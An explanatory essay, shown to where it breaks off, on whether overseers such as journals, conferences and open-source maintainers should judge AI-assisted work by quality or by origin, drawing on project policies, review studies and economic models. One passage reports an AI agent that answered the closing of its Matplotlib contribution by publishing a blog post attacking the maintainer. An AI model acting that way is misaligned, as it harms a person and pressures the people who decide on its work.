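# Judging AI-Assisted Work by Its Quality or by Its Origin

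## The decision and the rules an overseer can choose

Anyone who accepts or rejects other people's work now has to decide how to treat work that an AI system made or helped to make. This includes journal editors, conference chairs, maintainers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and propose changes to) and staff who check AI output inside a company. They can judge the work only by its quality, or they can also consider how it was made and refuse AI-assisted work, check it more closely or ask a person to vouch for it. The choice matters more than it used to because large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that write text and code on request, produce plausible work faster than people can review it.

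In June 2025 Sasha Levin, a developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), told a conference audience that an LLM had written an entire patch, or proposed code change, that he had submitted under his own name. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reported the talk. Levin had reviewed and tested the patch, and it was already in version 6.15 of the kernel. It moved a lookup table from one of the kernel's programming interfaces to another, and it worked. It also removed a marker, `__read_mostly`, which affects where the table sits in memory, and the accompanying note didn't mention this. Readers of the article noticed the removal within hours. The damage was slight, since one reader pointed out that the marker is only a performance hint and that losing it might even be an improvement.

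The maintainer who had accepted the patch learned of its origin from the article and commented under it that he would have looked deeper had he known. In a second comment (nevets, 2025, in *ReviewGPT*), he explained that he had missed the dropped marker because he thought Levin had written the patch, and Levin would not have removed it without saying so. Levin, who wrote the kernel file that defines the new table, had missed it too. Another reader saw no problem, arguing that nobody declares which text editor they use and that only the correctness of a patch matters.

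The maintainer's belief that he would have caught the fault is hindsight, and nobody can test it. But his account shows that he decided how closely to read the patch partly based on who he thought had written it, and he was wrong about who that was.

The overseer is the person or body that decides whether to accept a piece of work, and the reviewer is the person or AI system that assesses it for the overseer. The kernel maintainer was both, but at a conference they are usually different people. Origin, also called provenance, means how the work came about and who produced it, including how much of it an AI did. The fact that an LLM typed the line is part of the patch's origin. Merit means the quality of the work as it stands, whoever or whatever produced it. The missing marker affects the patch's merit.

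### How much of the work the AI did

Asking whether researchers used AI at all now hardly separates one machine-learning submission from another. For *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, an experiment on how AI reviewers react to AI-use statements, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read the statements of 160 papers drawn at random from the submissions to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference. One paper mentioned AI only as part of its method. The researchers sorted the other 159 by the most that the AI had done.

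| Level | What the AI did at most | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing help | Polished or translated text, searched the literature, formatted, made figures | 61 |
| Code | Helped to write or debug code | 37 |
| Research help | Supplied ideas, analysis or feedback that the authors then acted on | 37 |
| Agent | Did research work largely on its own, such as running experiments | 24 |

All 159 papers reported using AI, so a rule against any AI use would have excluded every one. A rule against agents doing the research would have excluded 24, or about 15%. These counts rely on what authors chose to disclose, and some disclosures were vague. Help with "writing this paper", for example, could mean correcting the grammar or doing part of the research. Leysen and colleagues assigned each vague statement to the lowest level of AI use it could describe, so the higher levels may well be undercounted.

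Software projects have the same trouble drawing a line. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found projects that ask contributors to declare one of three levels, roughly human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated. One of them, the computer-vision project Kornia, acknowledges that the boundary between the last two is fuzzy and promises not to punish anyone over it. Other projects require a declaration only when the AI's part was "significant" or "substantial", and mostly leave those words undefined. The game engine project Godot defines them and presumes that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* exempt spelling fixes, the completion of variable names and purely mechanical renaming. Any rule based on origin needs a line of this kind, and honest contributors whose work falls near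 it will interpret it differently.

### Five rules

An origin ban rejects work in which AI did more than a stated amount. The QEMU project, which makes software that lets one kind of computer imitate another, declines any contribution it believes to contain or derive from AI-generated content. As of 11 November 2026, the catalogue Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans, including QEMU. A project may ban AI-generated work for reasons other than the quality of the finished code. The photo server project immich asks people not to send LLM-generated changes because they need so much back-and-forth before they can be accepted, according to its policy as quoted in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026).

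Under a merit rule, origin plays no part in the decision. The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* applies this rule to the foundation's projects, which should develop and review AI-generated code no differently from any other code. However, the AI tool's terms must not conflict with the project's licence, and the contributor must have permission for any third-party material in the output. Provenance therefore still matters for ownership, which can't be judged from the code's quality. The database project ClickHouse goes further and tells contributors that they need not mention AI, which it regards as a normal tool like a keyboard.

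ICLR's statements come from a disclosure rule, which requires submitters to say how they used AI, whatever the overseer then does with the answer. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section on AI use and lists which research tasks authors must disclose and which they are only encouraged to disclose. They must disclose help with proofs, hypotheses and the interpretation of results. The division is odd in places. Authors must report that AI helped to "implement methods" but not that it helped to create or edit software code, and many authors would have trouble saying which they had done.

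The kernel guidelines contain a scrutiny rule, under which the work's origin affects how closely the reviewer checks it but not whether the overseer accepts it. Contributors who generate their work automatically should expect extra scrutiny "in proportion to how much of it was generated", which can mean more testing or a place further back in the queue. Maintainers do not have to follow this rule, and each may instead treat the work like any other contribution or reject it outright. A contributor may therefore face a merit rule in one part of the kernel and a ban in another.

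LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, has an accountability rule. It accepts work of any origin if a named person has checked it, can explain it and answers for it. Contributors may use any tools they like, but they must read and review everything the LLM wrote before asking anyone else to, and they must be able to answer questions about it during the review. The contributor always counts as the author. AI agents therefore may not post to the project without a human's approval.

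### Deciding whether to accept and how hard to check

The rules differ partly because they apply to different decisions. An overseer has to decide how much to check a piece of work, and then whether to accept it.

| Rule | Effect of origin on acceptance | Effect of origin on checking | What the overseer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin ban | Decisive | Banned work gets no check of its quality | How much the AI did |
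| Merit rule | None | None | Nothing about origin |
| Disclosure rule | None by itself | None by itself | Nothing beforehand; the rule supplies the information |
| Scrutiny rule | None | Sets the depth of the check | How much the AI did |
| Accountability rule | None, if a person answers for the work | None by itself | Who answers for it |

A ban and a merit rule cannot both apply to the same piece of work, but a project can ban AI for some work and apply a milder rule to the rest. LLVM forbids AI for issues labelled "good first issue", small tasks that it keeps as practice for newcomers, and allows it nearly everywhere else. A scrutiny rule keeps the acceptance standard of a merit rule but lets the work's origin affect how it is checked, so it needs either disclosure or some way to detect AI use. Disclosure and accountability rules are easy to combine, and OpenInfra, a foundation for open-source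 infrastructure software, asks for both. It welcomes AI, but asks that a human author understand the work and sign it off, and that contributors record any material AI use alongside the code. It applies the same quality standard to all work.

Levin's patch would have been accepted under a merit rule, despite its slight fault. It would also have been accepted under an accountability rule, since Levin had reviewed and tested the code and knew that part of the kernel better than almost anyone. A competent person answered for the work, and the missing marker still went unnoticed. Reviewers following a scrutiny rule might have caught it, provided that Levin had disclosed the LLM's part. A ban also depends on disclosure, so if Levin had said nothing, the patch would have gone in just as it did.

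*On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes how kernel developers debated this question in the weeks after the talk. Some wanted to settle first whether the kernel should take LLM-written patches at all, and several feared a flood of patches that their submitters could not explain. Kees Cook argued that a ban would be "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". Mark Brown expected people to use the tools quietly whatever the rule was, and thought this was a reason to encourage openness. Levin proposed a tag to mark LLM-assisted patches, though he had earlier defended not disclosing his LLM use by pointing out that the kernel had taken patches from older automated tools for over a decade. The maintainer replied that people who sent those patches said so in the accompanying note.

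The result combines three of the five rules. The guidelines with the scrutiny clause are dated 20 January 2026 in the change log (Linux kernel, 2026). Dave Hansen, who submitted them, said they clarified what the community had expected for years. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page adds an "Assisted-by" tag for disclosure and reserves the formal sign-off for humans, who take full responsibility for what they send.

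### Two ways to be wrong

An overseer can accept bad work or reject good work, and these mistakes harm different people. Accepting bad work harms those who rely on it, such as users whose software fails, researchers who build on a false result, and the developer who has to trace the fault two years later. The overseer usually hears about the problem eventually. When an overseer rejects good work, the submitter's effort is wasted and everyone else misses an improvement they never knew was available, so if anyone complains, it is the submitter.

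In February 2026, an AI agent with the account name crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". The maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the submission. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh and telling him to "judge the code, not the coder". In a later post, *Two Hours of War*, crabby-rathbun (2026) put the speed-up at 36% and complained that Shambaugh had closed the submission without a technical review, saying only that the issue was meant for human contributors. The attack on Shambaugh does not support the agent's argument, but the complaint about the missing review is accurate, if limited. It is hard to say whether Matplotlib lost anything by the closure, because a project that rejects work for its origin does not assess its quality.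 A project with a ban will therefore tend to underestimate how much good work it turns away.

Reviewing takes time and effort even when the verdict is right. The LLVM project uses the term "extractive contribution" for unreviewed LLM output sent to maintainers, who have to do the thinking the sender skipped. Its guiding principle is that a contribution should be worth more than the time maintainers spend reviewing it.

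A calculation with assumed numbers shows how the errors trade off. Suppose that 40 submissions exceed the limit of a proposed ban, that 28 are sound and 12 defective, and that ordinary review rejects half of the defective ones and none of the sound ones. A merit rule then accepts 28 sound submissions and 6 defective ones. A perfectly enforced ban rejects all 40, which prevents 6 bad acceptances but loses 28 good submissions. Leaving aside the reviewing time it saves, the ban is worthwhile only if one bad acceptance does more than about 4.7 times the harm of losing one good submission (28 divided by 6). The harm from a dropped performance hint is far below that threshold, while the harm from a security hole in an operating system is probably far above it. If closer checking would reject 9 of the 12 defective submissions, a scrutiny rule accepts all 28 sound ones and 3 defective ones, but it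 requires extra work on 40 reviews.

### What open-source projects do now

Most of the popular open-source projects that have an AI policy allow AI with conditions. Hora and Robbes searched 1,000 of the most popular active repositories on GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source code, and found AI policies in only 118. Of those policies, 78% allow AI assistance and 22% discourage it; 51% require disclosure and 74% require a human in the loop.

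A larger study by the same two researchers and Stefano Zacchiroli followed in September 2026. It covered 2,000 popular repositories, of which 245 (12%) had a written policy, and added 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281 policies. The 12% looks low compared with the adoption of coding agents, which an estimate cited by Hora and colleagues for early 2026 puts at close to 30% across GitHub and 76% among new projects.

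| Provision in the 281 policies | Share |
|---|---|
| Permit or encourage AI in code | 83.3% |
| Forbid AI in code | 14.9% |
| Require a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Require disclosure | 48.8% |
| Make the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

The two studies used different samples and categories. The first counted policies that discourage AI and the second counted those that forbid it, so the rise from 78% to 83.3% does not establish a trend towards leniency. The figures do suggest that outright bans are a minority choice, and only 15 of the 281 policies forbid AI for every kind of contribution. Many policies combine several rules. The most frequent combination, found in 35 projects, covers code, human involvement, disclosure and accountability. No policy states that the contributor is free of responsibility.

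Projects are stricter about discussion than about code. Some 27.8% of the policies forbid AI-written comments and discussion, twice the share that permits them, and some of these projects accept AI-written code. Many policies also state what happens to low-quality AI submissions. Hora and colleagues counted 188 such countermeasures. In 91 of them, maintainers close the proposed change with little or no review. In another 39 they ban or block the user, and in 26 they bar autonomous agents.

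These rules are new and still changing. Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, of which 8 dated from 2025 and 84 from 2026. Maintainers had already revised 51% of them. Only 31 of the 196 recorded changes came with a clear reason. The most common was to tighten quality control (8), followed by clarifying disclosure rules (7), strengthening human accountability (5) and restricting the use of AI (3). NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, replaced its ban on AI-generated changes with guidance for coding agents. The September study lists the search engine Meilisearch as a project that asks contributors to disclose their AI tools. By 11 November, according to Open Source Says No, it was refusing all AI-generated content from outside contributors, including comments.

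## What acceptance is meant to certify

How the origin of a piece of work should count depends on what an overseer vouches for by accepting it. A maintainer who accepts a small bug fix vouches mainly that the code works. A university that passes a thesis vouches that the student has shown they can do research. A project that takes on a large new component also begins a working relationship with the contributor, because someone will have to repair the component and answer questions about it for years.

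When the overseer certifies a product, origin matters only as evidence of its quality. A correct proof is correct even if an LLM wrote it, and knowing the author can at most help a reviewer decide where to look for errors. When the overseer certifies a person's skill, origin is part of what they are judging. A flawless essay written by a chatbot is almost no evidence of the student's skill, so an examiner who judged only the essay's quality would ignore the purpose of the exam. In a continuing relationship, the overseer needs to know who will answer for the work later. The tools that person used matter much less, as long as the person understands the result.

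Two philosophy departments restricted student use of AI in November 2026 out of concern for students' skills rather than the quality of their essays. Weinberg (2026), in *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use*, reports that Trinity College in Connecticut forbids AI in its philosophy courses for any purpose, including brainstorming and summarising the reading, because the courses exist to cultivate students' abilities to think, read and write. Weinberg (2026), in *Albany Philosophy's AI Policy*, describes a narrower rule for theses and dissertations at Albany. Students there may not let AI write any part of the text, but they may use it for small edits to a sentence or less.

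Examiners can also test skill directly. In Western University's *AI and Authorship in Assessment*, Cortney Hanna-Benson suggests asking whether students can account for what they submitted, explain their choices and defend the argument, as candidates do in a thesis defence. This makes it less important to know who drafted the text. But a student may be able to defend an essay that they could not have written, so if the course teaches writing, the examiner still needs to see the student write.

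The same distinction explains part of the Matplotlib dispute. The AI agent's demand to "judge the code, not the coder" makes sense for someone certifying a product. However, if a project sets some issues aside so that newcomers can learn by fixing them, an agent's patch might make the chart library faster, but it can't give a newcomer that experience.

### Journals certify papers and people

Some overseers certify more than one thing at once. The Stanford Daily's *Letter from the Editors* (2026), which explains the student newspaper's ban on AI-generated work, describes the paper as devoted to both informing the public and training journalists. Similarly, readers use academic journals to find good papers, and universities use them to find good researchers.

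Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue in *Publishing Robots* that a philosophy journal's main purpose is to find and spread good papers. They imagine Bob, who wakes to find he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. He submits it with an honest explanation, and the reviewers accept it. They think the journal should surely still publish it, although Bob's conscious mind had no part in the writing. If Bob builds a career on sleepwriting but is a terrible philosopher when awake, hiring committees may misjudge him, but Eva and colleagues consider that the committees' problem. Editors who judge anonymous submissions do not consider what a publication will do for the author's career. The three philosophers would therefore let journals publish excellent AI-written papers if a human sponsor has checked each one and vouches for it, and they would limit how many such papers a journal reviews.

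*Philosophy & Public Affairs* tried something close to this in the summer of 2026 and then decided against it. The journal knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude, an LLM made by Anthropic. The philosopher Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis, corrected errors and developed some of the arguments. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compared his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. The article disclosed Claude's part and came with a report on how the two had worked, as Svensson (2026) notes in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, a Swedish essay on the case. Claude is not listed as a co-author because the publisher, Wiley, does not allow it. Goldstein defended the method by its results, saying that his goal was "to discover new, important truths" (quoted in Linacre 2026, *Philosophically speaking*) and that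 he thought using AI well produced more of them.

Later in August the journal prohibited AI-authored content. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, reported the journal's reasoning in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. The journal argued that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to share knowledge but few other ways to credential people. This argument would hold even if Goldstein's article were excellent.

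The objection that AI-written papers would make publication a misleading credential is stronger than Eva and colleagues allow. Editors do ignore what one paper will do for one author, but they may still need to consider whether publication in general remains a good sign of ability. But the credential is misleading because of the byline, which the journal can change without rejecting the paper. According to Weinberg's *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* (2026), the philosopher Kyle van Oosterum holds that writers may ask an LLM for any help they could properly ask of a human, but may not take credit for an article it wrote. Eva and colleagues suggest printing the AI's name next to the sponsor's, so that a hiring committee could discount the paper while philosophers could still read it. This works only if authors are honest about what the AI did.

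### Academic selection as a market for lemons

When authors are dishonest, universities face a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 using the market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find the offer too low and withdraw. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer even less and more owners of better cars withdraw.

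Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, describe the same information gap in academic selection. If researchers hide their AI use and nobody can detect it, a committee can't tell whether a publication record reflects skill at research or skill at using AI. Hiring, promotion and grant committees use past work to predict what a person will be able to do, so their predictions get worse. The chairs of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, have raised a similar worry about who gets credit for papers.

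Suppose that 100 people apply for research posts and 20 of them are strong researchers. Without AI, 16 of the strong applicants and 8 of the other 80 have excellent publication records, so an applicant with an excellent record has a 67% chance of being strong (16 out of 24). If hidden AI use raises the number of excellent records among the other 80 from 8 to 40, that chance falls to 29% (16 out of 56), not far above the 20% chance for an applicant chosen at random. The journals may have been right to accept every additional paper, but the hiring committee would still have lost most of the information it used to get from publication records.

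A further step in Akerlof's argument may also apply here. A careful researcher who works without AI and publishes less gets no credit for the difference, which is a reason to start using AI or to leave. The strength of this effect depends on whether committees have other ways to judge people. A committee can question a candidate at length about their papers, much as a buyer can pay a mechanic to inspect a car. The effect also depends on the job. Eva and colleagues point out that the sleepwriting Bob does produce research, however odd his method, and a university that wants only papers has little reason to complain. But he is the wrong hire if the university also wants him to train students or to notice when an AI is wrong.

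One reply to the lemons argument is that nobody should care how a scientist got a good result. Castellacci and colleagues consider this reply by comparing science with chess. Computer help counts as cheating in a chess tournament because the tournament exists to compare players' unaided reasoning, whereas science exists to produce knowledge. They only partly accept this contrast because scientific institutions award jobs and grants as well as publishing results. A hiring committee reading a list of publications is closer to a tournament judge than to a reader who wants to know whether a drug works.

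They also object that if nobody can reconstruct how an AI arrived at an insight, nobody can verify that the method was reproducible. This matters less for a proof, which a mathematician can check line by line without knowing how anyone found it. But the reader of a laboratory study can't tell from the text that the experiment took place, so even an overseer who cares only about the product needs to know where the data came from.

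### The dispute over excellent AI-written papers

In 2026, philosophers debated reasons beyond credentials for turning away AI-written work in the comments under Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*. Kenny Easwaran, a journal editor, thought that a worthwhile paper could consist largely of AI-composed text, but only one of the dozen or so submissions he suspected of being AI-written had so far looked promising enough to send to a referee. Daniel Greco, who has handled such papers as an editor and a referee, had not yet seen a good one. Both could therefore reject what they received for being poor, but they were uneasy about rejecting a paper that they would have accepted from a human. Greco compared such a paper to a mathematical proof, which is valuable for the understanding it gives its readers, whoever wrote it.

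A commenter called Nick objected that this counts the benefits to readers but leaves out the harm to everyone who would otherwise have done the work. If AI wrote 90% of excellent papers in 2035, the few remaining graduate students would lose the chance to do something their teachers found deeply rewarding, in return for a somewhat better defence of a familiar thesis. Nick also feared that mechanisation gives more power to the people who own the machines. Better AI papers do not weaken his objection, because they would replace even more human work.

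Greco shared the anxiety but did not think it justified a ban. He argued that a doctor who has spent years looking for a cancer cure might feel a loss if someone else found one, but that it would be perverse to obstruct the cure to keep the search going. Philosophers are in the same position if they write papers to benefit other people. If they keep AI out to preserve the activity, they are treating philosophy as a game in the philosopher Bernard Suits's sense, in which players accept obstacles because they make the activity possible. Curing cancer is worth almost any loss of job satisfaction, but it is much less obvious that one more excellent philosophy paper is.

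Daniel Groll found a different weakness in the comparison. A patient can benefit from a drug without understanding it, but a philosophy paper is no use until someone appreciates its argument. People learn to appreciate philosophy largely by doing it, so if they hand the work to AI, they may lose the ability to benefit from what it writes, however good it is. Greco replied that he knew early on he would never prove important theorems in mathematics, but he still gained a great deal from working through other people's proofs. Readers of AI-written philosophy would have to work through the arguments in the same way. Groll later added, more hopefully, that people have no use for philosophy they can't understand, so they have a reason to keep AI's contributions understandable.

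In October, the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* published a policy that rests on a view close to Groll's (BJPS 2026). Its editors regard philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims to cultivate understanding as well as to generate truths. They strongly discourage authors from using AI to produce arguments, proofs or examples, or even to make a paper more readable. The more an author uses AI in these ways, the more likely the editors are to reject the paper without review. They may allow AI to write the code for a formal model. The editors describe the policy as precautionary and expect to revise it.

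Eli Alshanetsky gave a more practical reason to worry about lost skills. He argued that outside mathematics and a few other fields where machines can check the answers, people judge an answer by comparing it with genuine alternatives. If every alternative also comes from an AI, they have no independent check, so some people must remain able to think of good alternatives themselves. Losing that ability should concern even an overseer who cares only about the product, because journal editors without capable human referees will eventually struggle to tell which papers are good.

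Some evidence suggests that AI can weaken learning, depending on how people use it. Castellacci and colleagues describe two experiments in which Lehmann and colleagues (2025) had people learn to program with or without an LLM. Average learning was about the same either way. Those who asked the LLM for solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more. Journal editors see only the finished paper and can't easily distinguish these two uses. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that neither bans nor disclosure rules solve the problem and that students need guidance on how to work with AI. Publication rules may still affect learning somewhat, since a student who can publish without learning to write has less reason to learn.

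### Code that a project may have no right to use

A project may also refuse AI-written code for legal reasons, however good the code is and however skilled the contributor. QEMU bases its ban on the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a standard declaration in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence. Under QEMU's policy, contributors can sign it properly only if they understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit. LLM training data includes large amounts of code under many licences, some of them incompatible with QEMU's, and the legal status of LLM output is unsettled. The project therefore considers it unclear how anyone could sign for AI-generated code, and it is unwilling to accept the risk. Contributors may still use AI for research or debugging as long as they don't submit its output.

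Closer review would not address this concern, because a function can work perfectly and still infringe someone's copyright. The counter-argument, reflected in the Linux Foundation's guidance, is that contributors can manage the risk themselves. Human programmers copy code too, and projects have long relied on their signatures. But a programmer who copies a function usually knows it, whereas someone who receives the same function from an LLM may not. Some coding tools can flag output that matches public code, which helps with close copies. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what a legal dispute would cost the project, so sensible projects can reach different answers.

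### A test for the overseer

An overseer who is unsure what they are certifying can imagine accepting a piece of work that turns out to be sound, then learning a month later that an AI produced it. They can then ask what they have lost.

| What the overseer has lost | What they meant to certify | How to treat origin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The product | At most, as a guide to checking |
| Grounds to believe that the author can do such work | A person's skill | As part of the judgment, unless they can test the person directly |
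| Someone who understands the work and will look after it | A continuing relation | Ask who answers for the work |
| Confidence that they may use or distribute it | The legal right to the work | Settle this separately from quality |

When more than one row applies, the overseer can often split the decision. A journal can publish a paper for its readers and state on the first page how much credit the author deserves. A project can accept a contributor's design and ask them to rewrite code whose licence is in doubt.

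Levin's kernel patch mostly belongs in the first row. When the maintainer learned that an LLM had written it, the code still worked and Levin was still accountable for it. Knowing the origin earlier would only have helped the maintainer decide how to check the patch.

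## When origin adds information to an assessment of merit

Even an overseer who cares only about the product may want to know its origin, because origin can be evidence of quality. The usual objection, which the agent in the Matplotlib dispute also made, is that this commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its source. On this view, whether a patch works doesn't depend on who wrote it.

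Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, agrees that the truth of a belief depends on its content, but argues that the way a belief arose can still be good evidence for it. If someone with good eyesight looks at a mat in daylight from a few feet away and believes a cat is on it, the cat is probably there, since beliefs formed this way are almost always true. An unreliable origin is weaker evidence. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time, so learning that a belief came from one doesn't show that the belief is false. The source would have to be wrong much more often than right to show that.

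This asymmetry is less reassuring for the work overseers judge. A random answer to a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right, but there are far more ways to write a broken patch than a working one, so a careless process will usually produce a broken patch. The overseer still needs evidence that the process was careless, and an LLM's involvement doesn't establish that.

In *The Genetic Fallacy*, on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argues that whether it is reasonable to appeal to an idea's origin depends on what other evidence is available. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but so many experiments have since confirmed it that appealing to its origin would be a fallacy. Appealing to origin is reasonable when the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move to a person who can't work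 through the possible continuations, because that person has to rely on knowing how the machine searches for moves. Yudkowsky adds that people who learn that an idea came from a bad source tend to keep finding support for it. An overseer who discovers the origin of a patch after accepting it would therefore do better to reread the patch than to recall why it had seemed fine.

### Screening off

In probability theory, one fact screens off another when knowing the first makes the second uninformative. Knowing that it is January makes it more likely that a pond is frozen, but someone already standing on the ice learns nothing more about the pond from the calendar. For a piece of work, the condition is

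P(sound | contents, origin) = P(sound | contents)

Once a reviewer knows everything in a work that affects its quality, learning its origin does not change the probability that the work is sound, because origin affects quality only through what ends up in the work. For example, anyone who compared the old and new lines of Levin's kernel patch could see that the marker was missing, regardless of who wrote them.

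A work's origin usually adds some information about its merit even after a reviewer has read it. A reviewer who can't follow a proof does better to ask whether its author is reliable. Even a capable reviewer sees only what the submitter included, and an experienced author is more likely to know about a counterexample or a failed earlier attempt that the submission doesn't mention. Judging whether a step is sound can also depend on years of experience that the reviewer lacks. Some preference for a trusted source is therefore justified even after a careful reading, although clear evidence in the work itself should easily outweigh it.

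### How much weight origin deserves

The economist Edmund Phelps published a model in 1972 that shows how much weight to give each kind of evidence. His employers judge job applicants by an imperfect test and by the average ability of the group each applicant belongs to. Economists call this statistical discrimination, because it can arise without any dislike of the group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write the model out, and it applies equally well to a reviewer who gives a piece of work a score and knows its origin:

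expected quality = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

w = variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of the reviewer's error)

Variance measures how widely values are spread, and w measures how reliable the score is, from 0 to 1. The model assumes that quality and error are independent and that both follow a bell curve. If the reviewer makes no errors, w is 1 and the group average drops out, so the score screens off the group. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, makes the same point about employers, who have no reason to consider an applicant's group if the test is perfect. Before anyone has read the work there is no score, so an overseer ordering a queue has only the group average.

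Suppose, using invented numbers, that human work has an average quality of 0 and AI work an average of −0.5. Quality has a variance of 1 within each group, and the overseer accepts work with an expected quality of at least 0.5. A reviewer gives one human submission and one AI submission the same score of 1.2.

If the reviewer's error also has a variance of 1, w is 0.5. The human submission's expected quality is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.60, so the overseer accepts it. The overseer rejects the AI submission because its origin lowers its expected quality to 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.35.

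If the error variance is only 0.1, w rises to about 0.91. The estimates are then about 1.09 and 1.05, and the overseer accepts both.

The required scores show the same difference. With the less accurate reviewer, human work needs 1.0 and AI work needs 1.5, and about 7% of AI submissions score between the two. With the more accurate reviewer, the scores are 0.55 and 0.60, and only about 1% of AI submissions fall in between. Whether origin should matter therefore depends largely on how accurate the reviewers are, which an overseer has to measure.

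### Origin and quality in conference reviews

The formula also needs group averages, and these are hard to obtain. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated how much of each text an LLM had written by comparing its word frequencies with those of known human and LLM text, and called a text LLM-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

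| Paper | Human review | LLM-assisted review |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| LLM-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 |

Human reviewers rated LLM-assisted papers almost a full point lower. The table also seems to show favouritism, since LLM-assisted reviews scored LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, but scored human papers only 0.25 points higher. The difference hardly changed when Sharma and colleagues allowed for each paper's subject area (0.376 points, 95% confidence interval 0.221 to 0.532).

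But the LLM-assisted papers may have been weaker to begin with, so the researchers took the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review and compared the two ratings of each paper. LLM-assisted reviews rated LLM-assisted papers 0.340 points higher than human reviews did, and human-written papers 0.244 points higher. The difference between these gaps had shrunk to 0.096 points (p = 0.058), which is weak evidence of favouritism. The researchers then sorted the papers into four quality bands, using one human review of each paper that they had excluded from the comparison, and found no significant difference within any band.

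The apparent favouritism arose mostly because LLM-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers of any origin, by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points, and LLM-assisted papers were more often weak. They made up 6.2% of papers in the lowest band (173 of 2,768) and 2.2% in the highest (29 of 1,316). Quality was therefore a confounder, a third factor that made reviewers seem to be responding to origin. The study doesn't entirely rule out favouritism. A regression that compared different papers within each band still found some among papers of middling quality, and the within-paper test could have missed a modest effect because it had only 65 or 66 LLM-assisted papers in each of the two middle bands.

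Reviews written entirely by an LLM had a more basic fault, which was that their scores barely changed with the quality of the paper. When Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to review a sample of papers, it rated almost all of them between 6 and 7. Such scores deserve very little weight in Phelps's formula. People who used an LLM to help with their reviews distinguished good papers from bad ones better than GPT-4o did.

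The researchers also examined metareviews, in which a senior reviewer sums up the reviews and recommends a decision. Among papers with the same review scores, those with LLM-assisted metareviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. The senior reviewers were evidently not just copying an LLM's verdict, because GPT-4o, writing metareviews alone, accepted only 19.1% of 230 papers, whereas the conference had accepted 46.5%.

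In the study, about 52% of the papers classified as LLM-assisted were in the lowest quality band, compared with 28% of the others, so a paper's origin did help predict its ratings. However, an overseer who rejected every paper classified as LLM-assisted would have removed only about 6% of the papers in the lowest band, along with 29 papers in the highest.

Treating 4.15 and 5.12 as the average merit of AI and human work would also be a mistake. Less experienced authors may use LLMs more and write weaker papers for unrelated reasons. Some reviewers may have recognised LLM prose and marked it down. The gap would then partly reflect their reaction to origin, and an overseer who adjusted for the group average would penalise the same papers twice. The measure also detects only text that resembles the output of the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It flagged 3.3% of papers at ICLR 2025, whereas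 every ICLR 2027 statement that Leysen and colleagues classified reported AI use. Authors who left obvious LLM text in their papers may have been careless in other ways too, so their average score is weak evidence about everyone else who uses AI.

In the lowest band, human reviewers rated LLM-assisted papers about a point below other papers, while the gap was close to zero in the highest band. Sharma and colleagues interpret this as a penalty on weak LLM-assisted papers. Phelps's formula offers another possible explanation for at least some of the gap. The bands are based on a single reviewer's rating, which contains error. If LLM-assisted papers are weaker on average, one that received a 3 is probably worse than a human paper that received a 3, and other reviewers would rate it lower without any prejudice. This doesn't explain why the gap nearly disappeared in the highest band, but that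 band had only 29 LLM-assisted papers, so the estimate is rough.

### When polish means less

The reviewer's score may be less reliable for one group than for the other, although the example has so far assumed that it is equally reliable for both. Reviewers rely partly on surface features such as fluent prose, length and a tidy structure, which used to take effort and so suggested that the author had taken care. An LLM can produce these features for a weak paper as easily as for a strong one.

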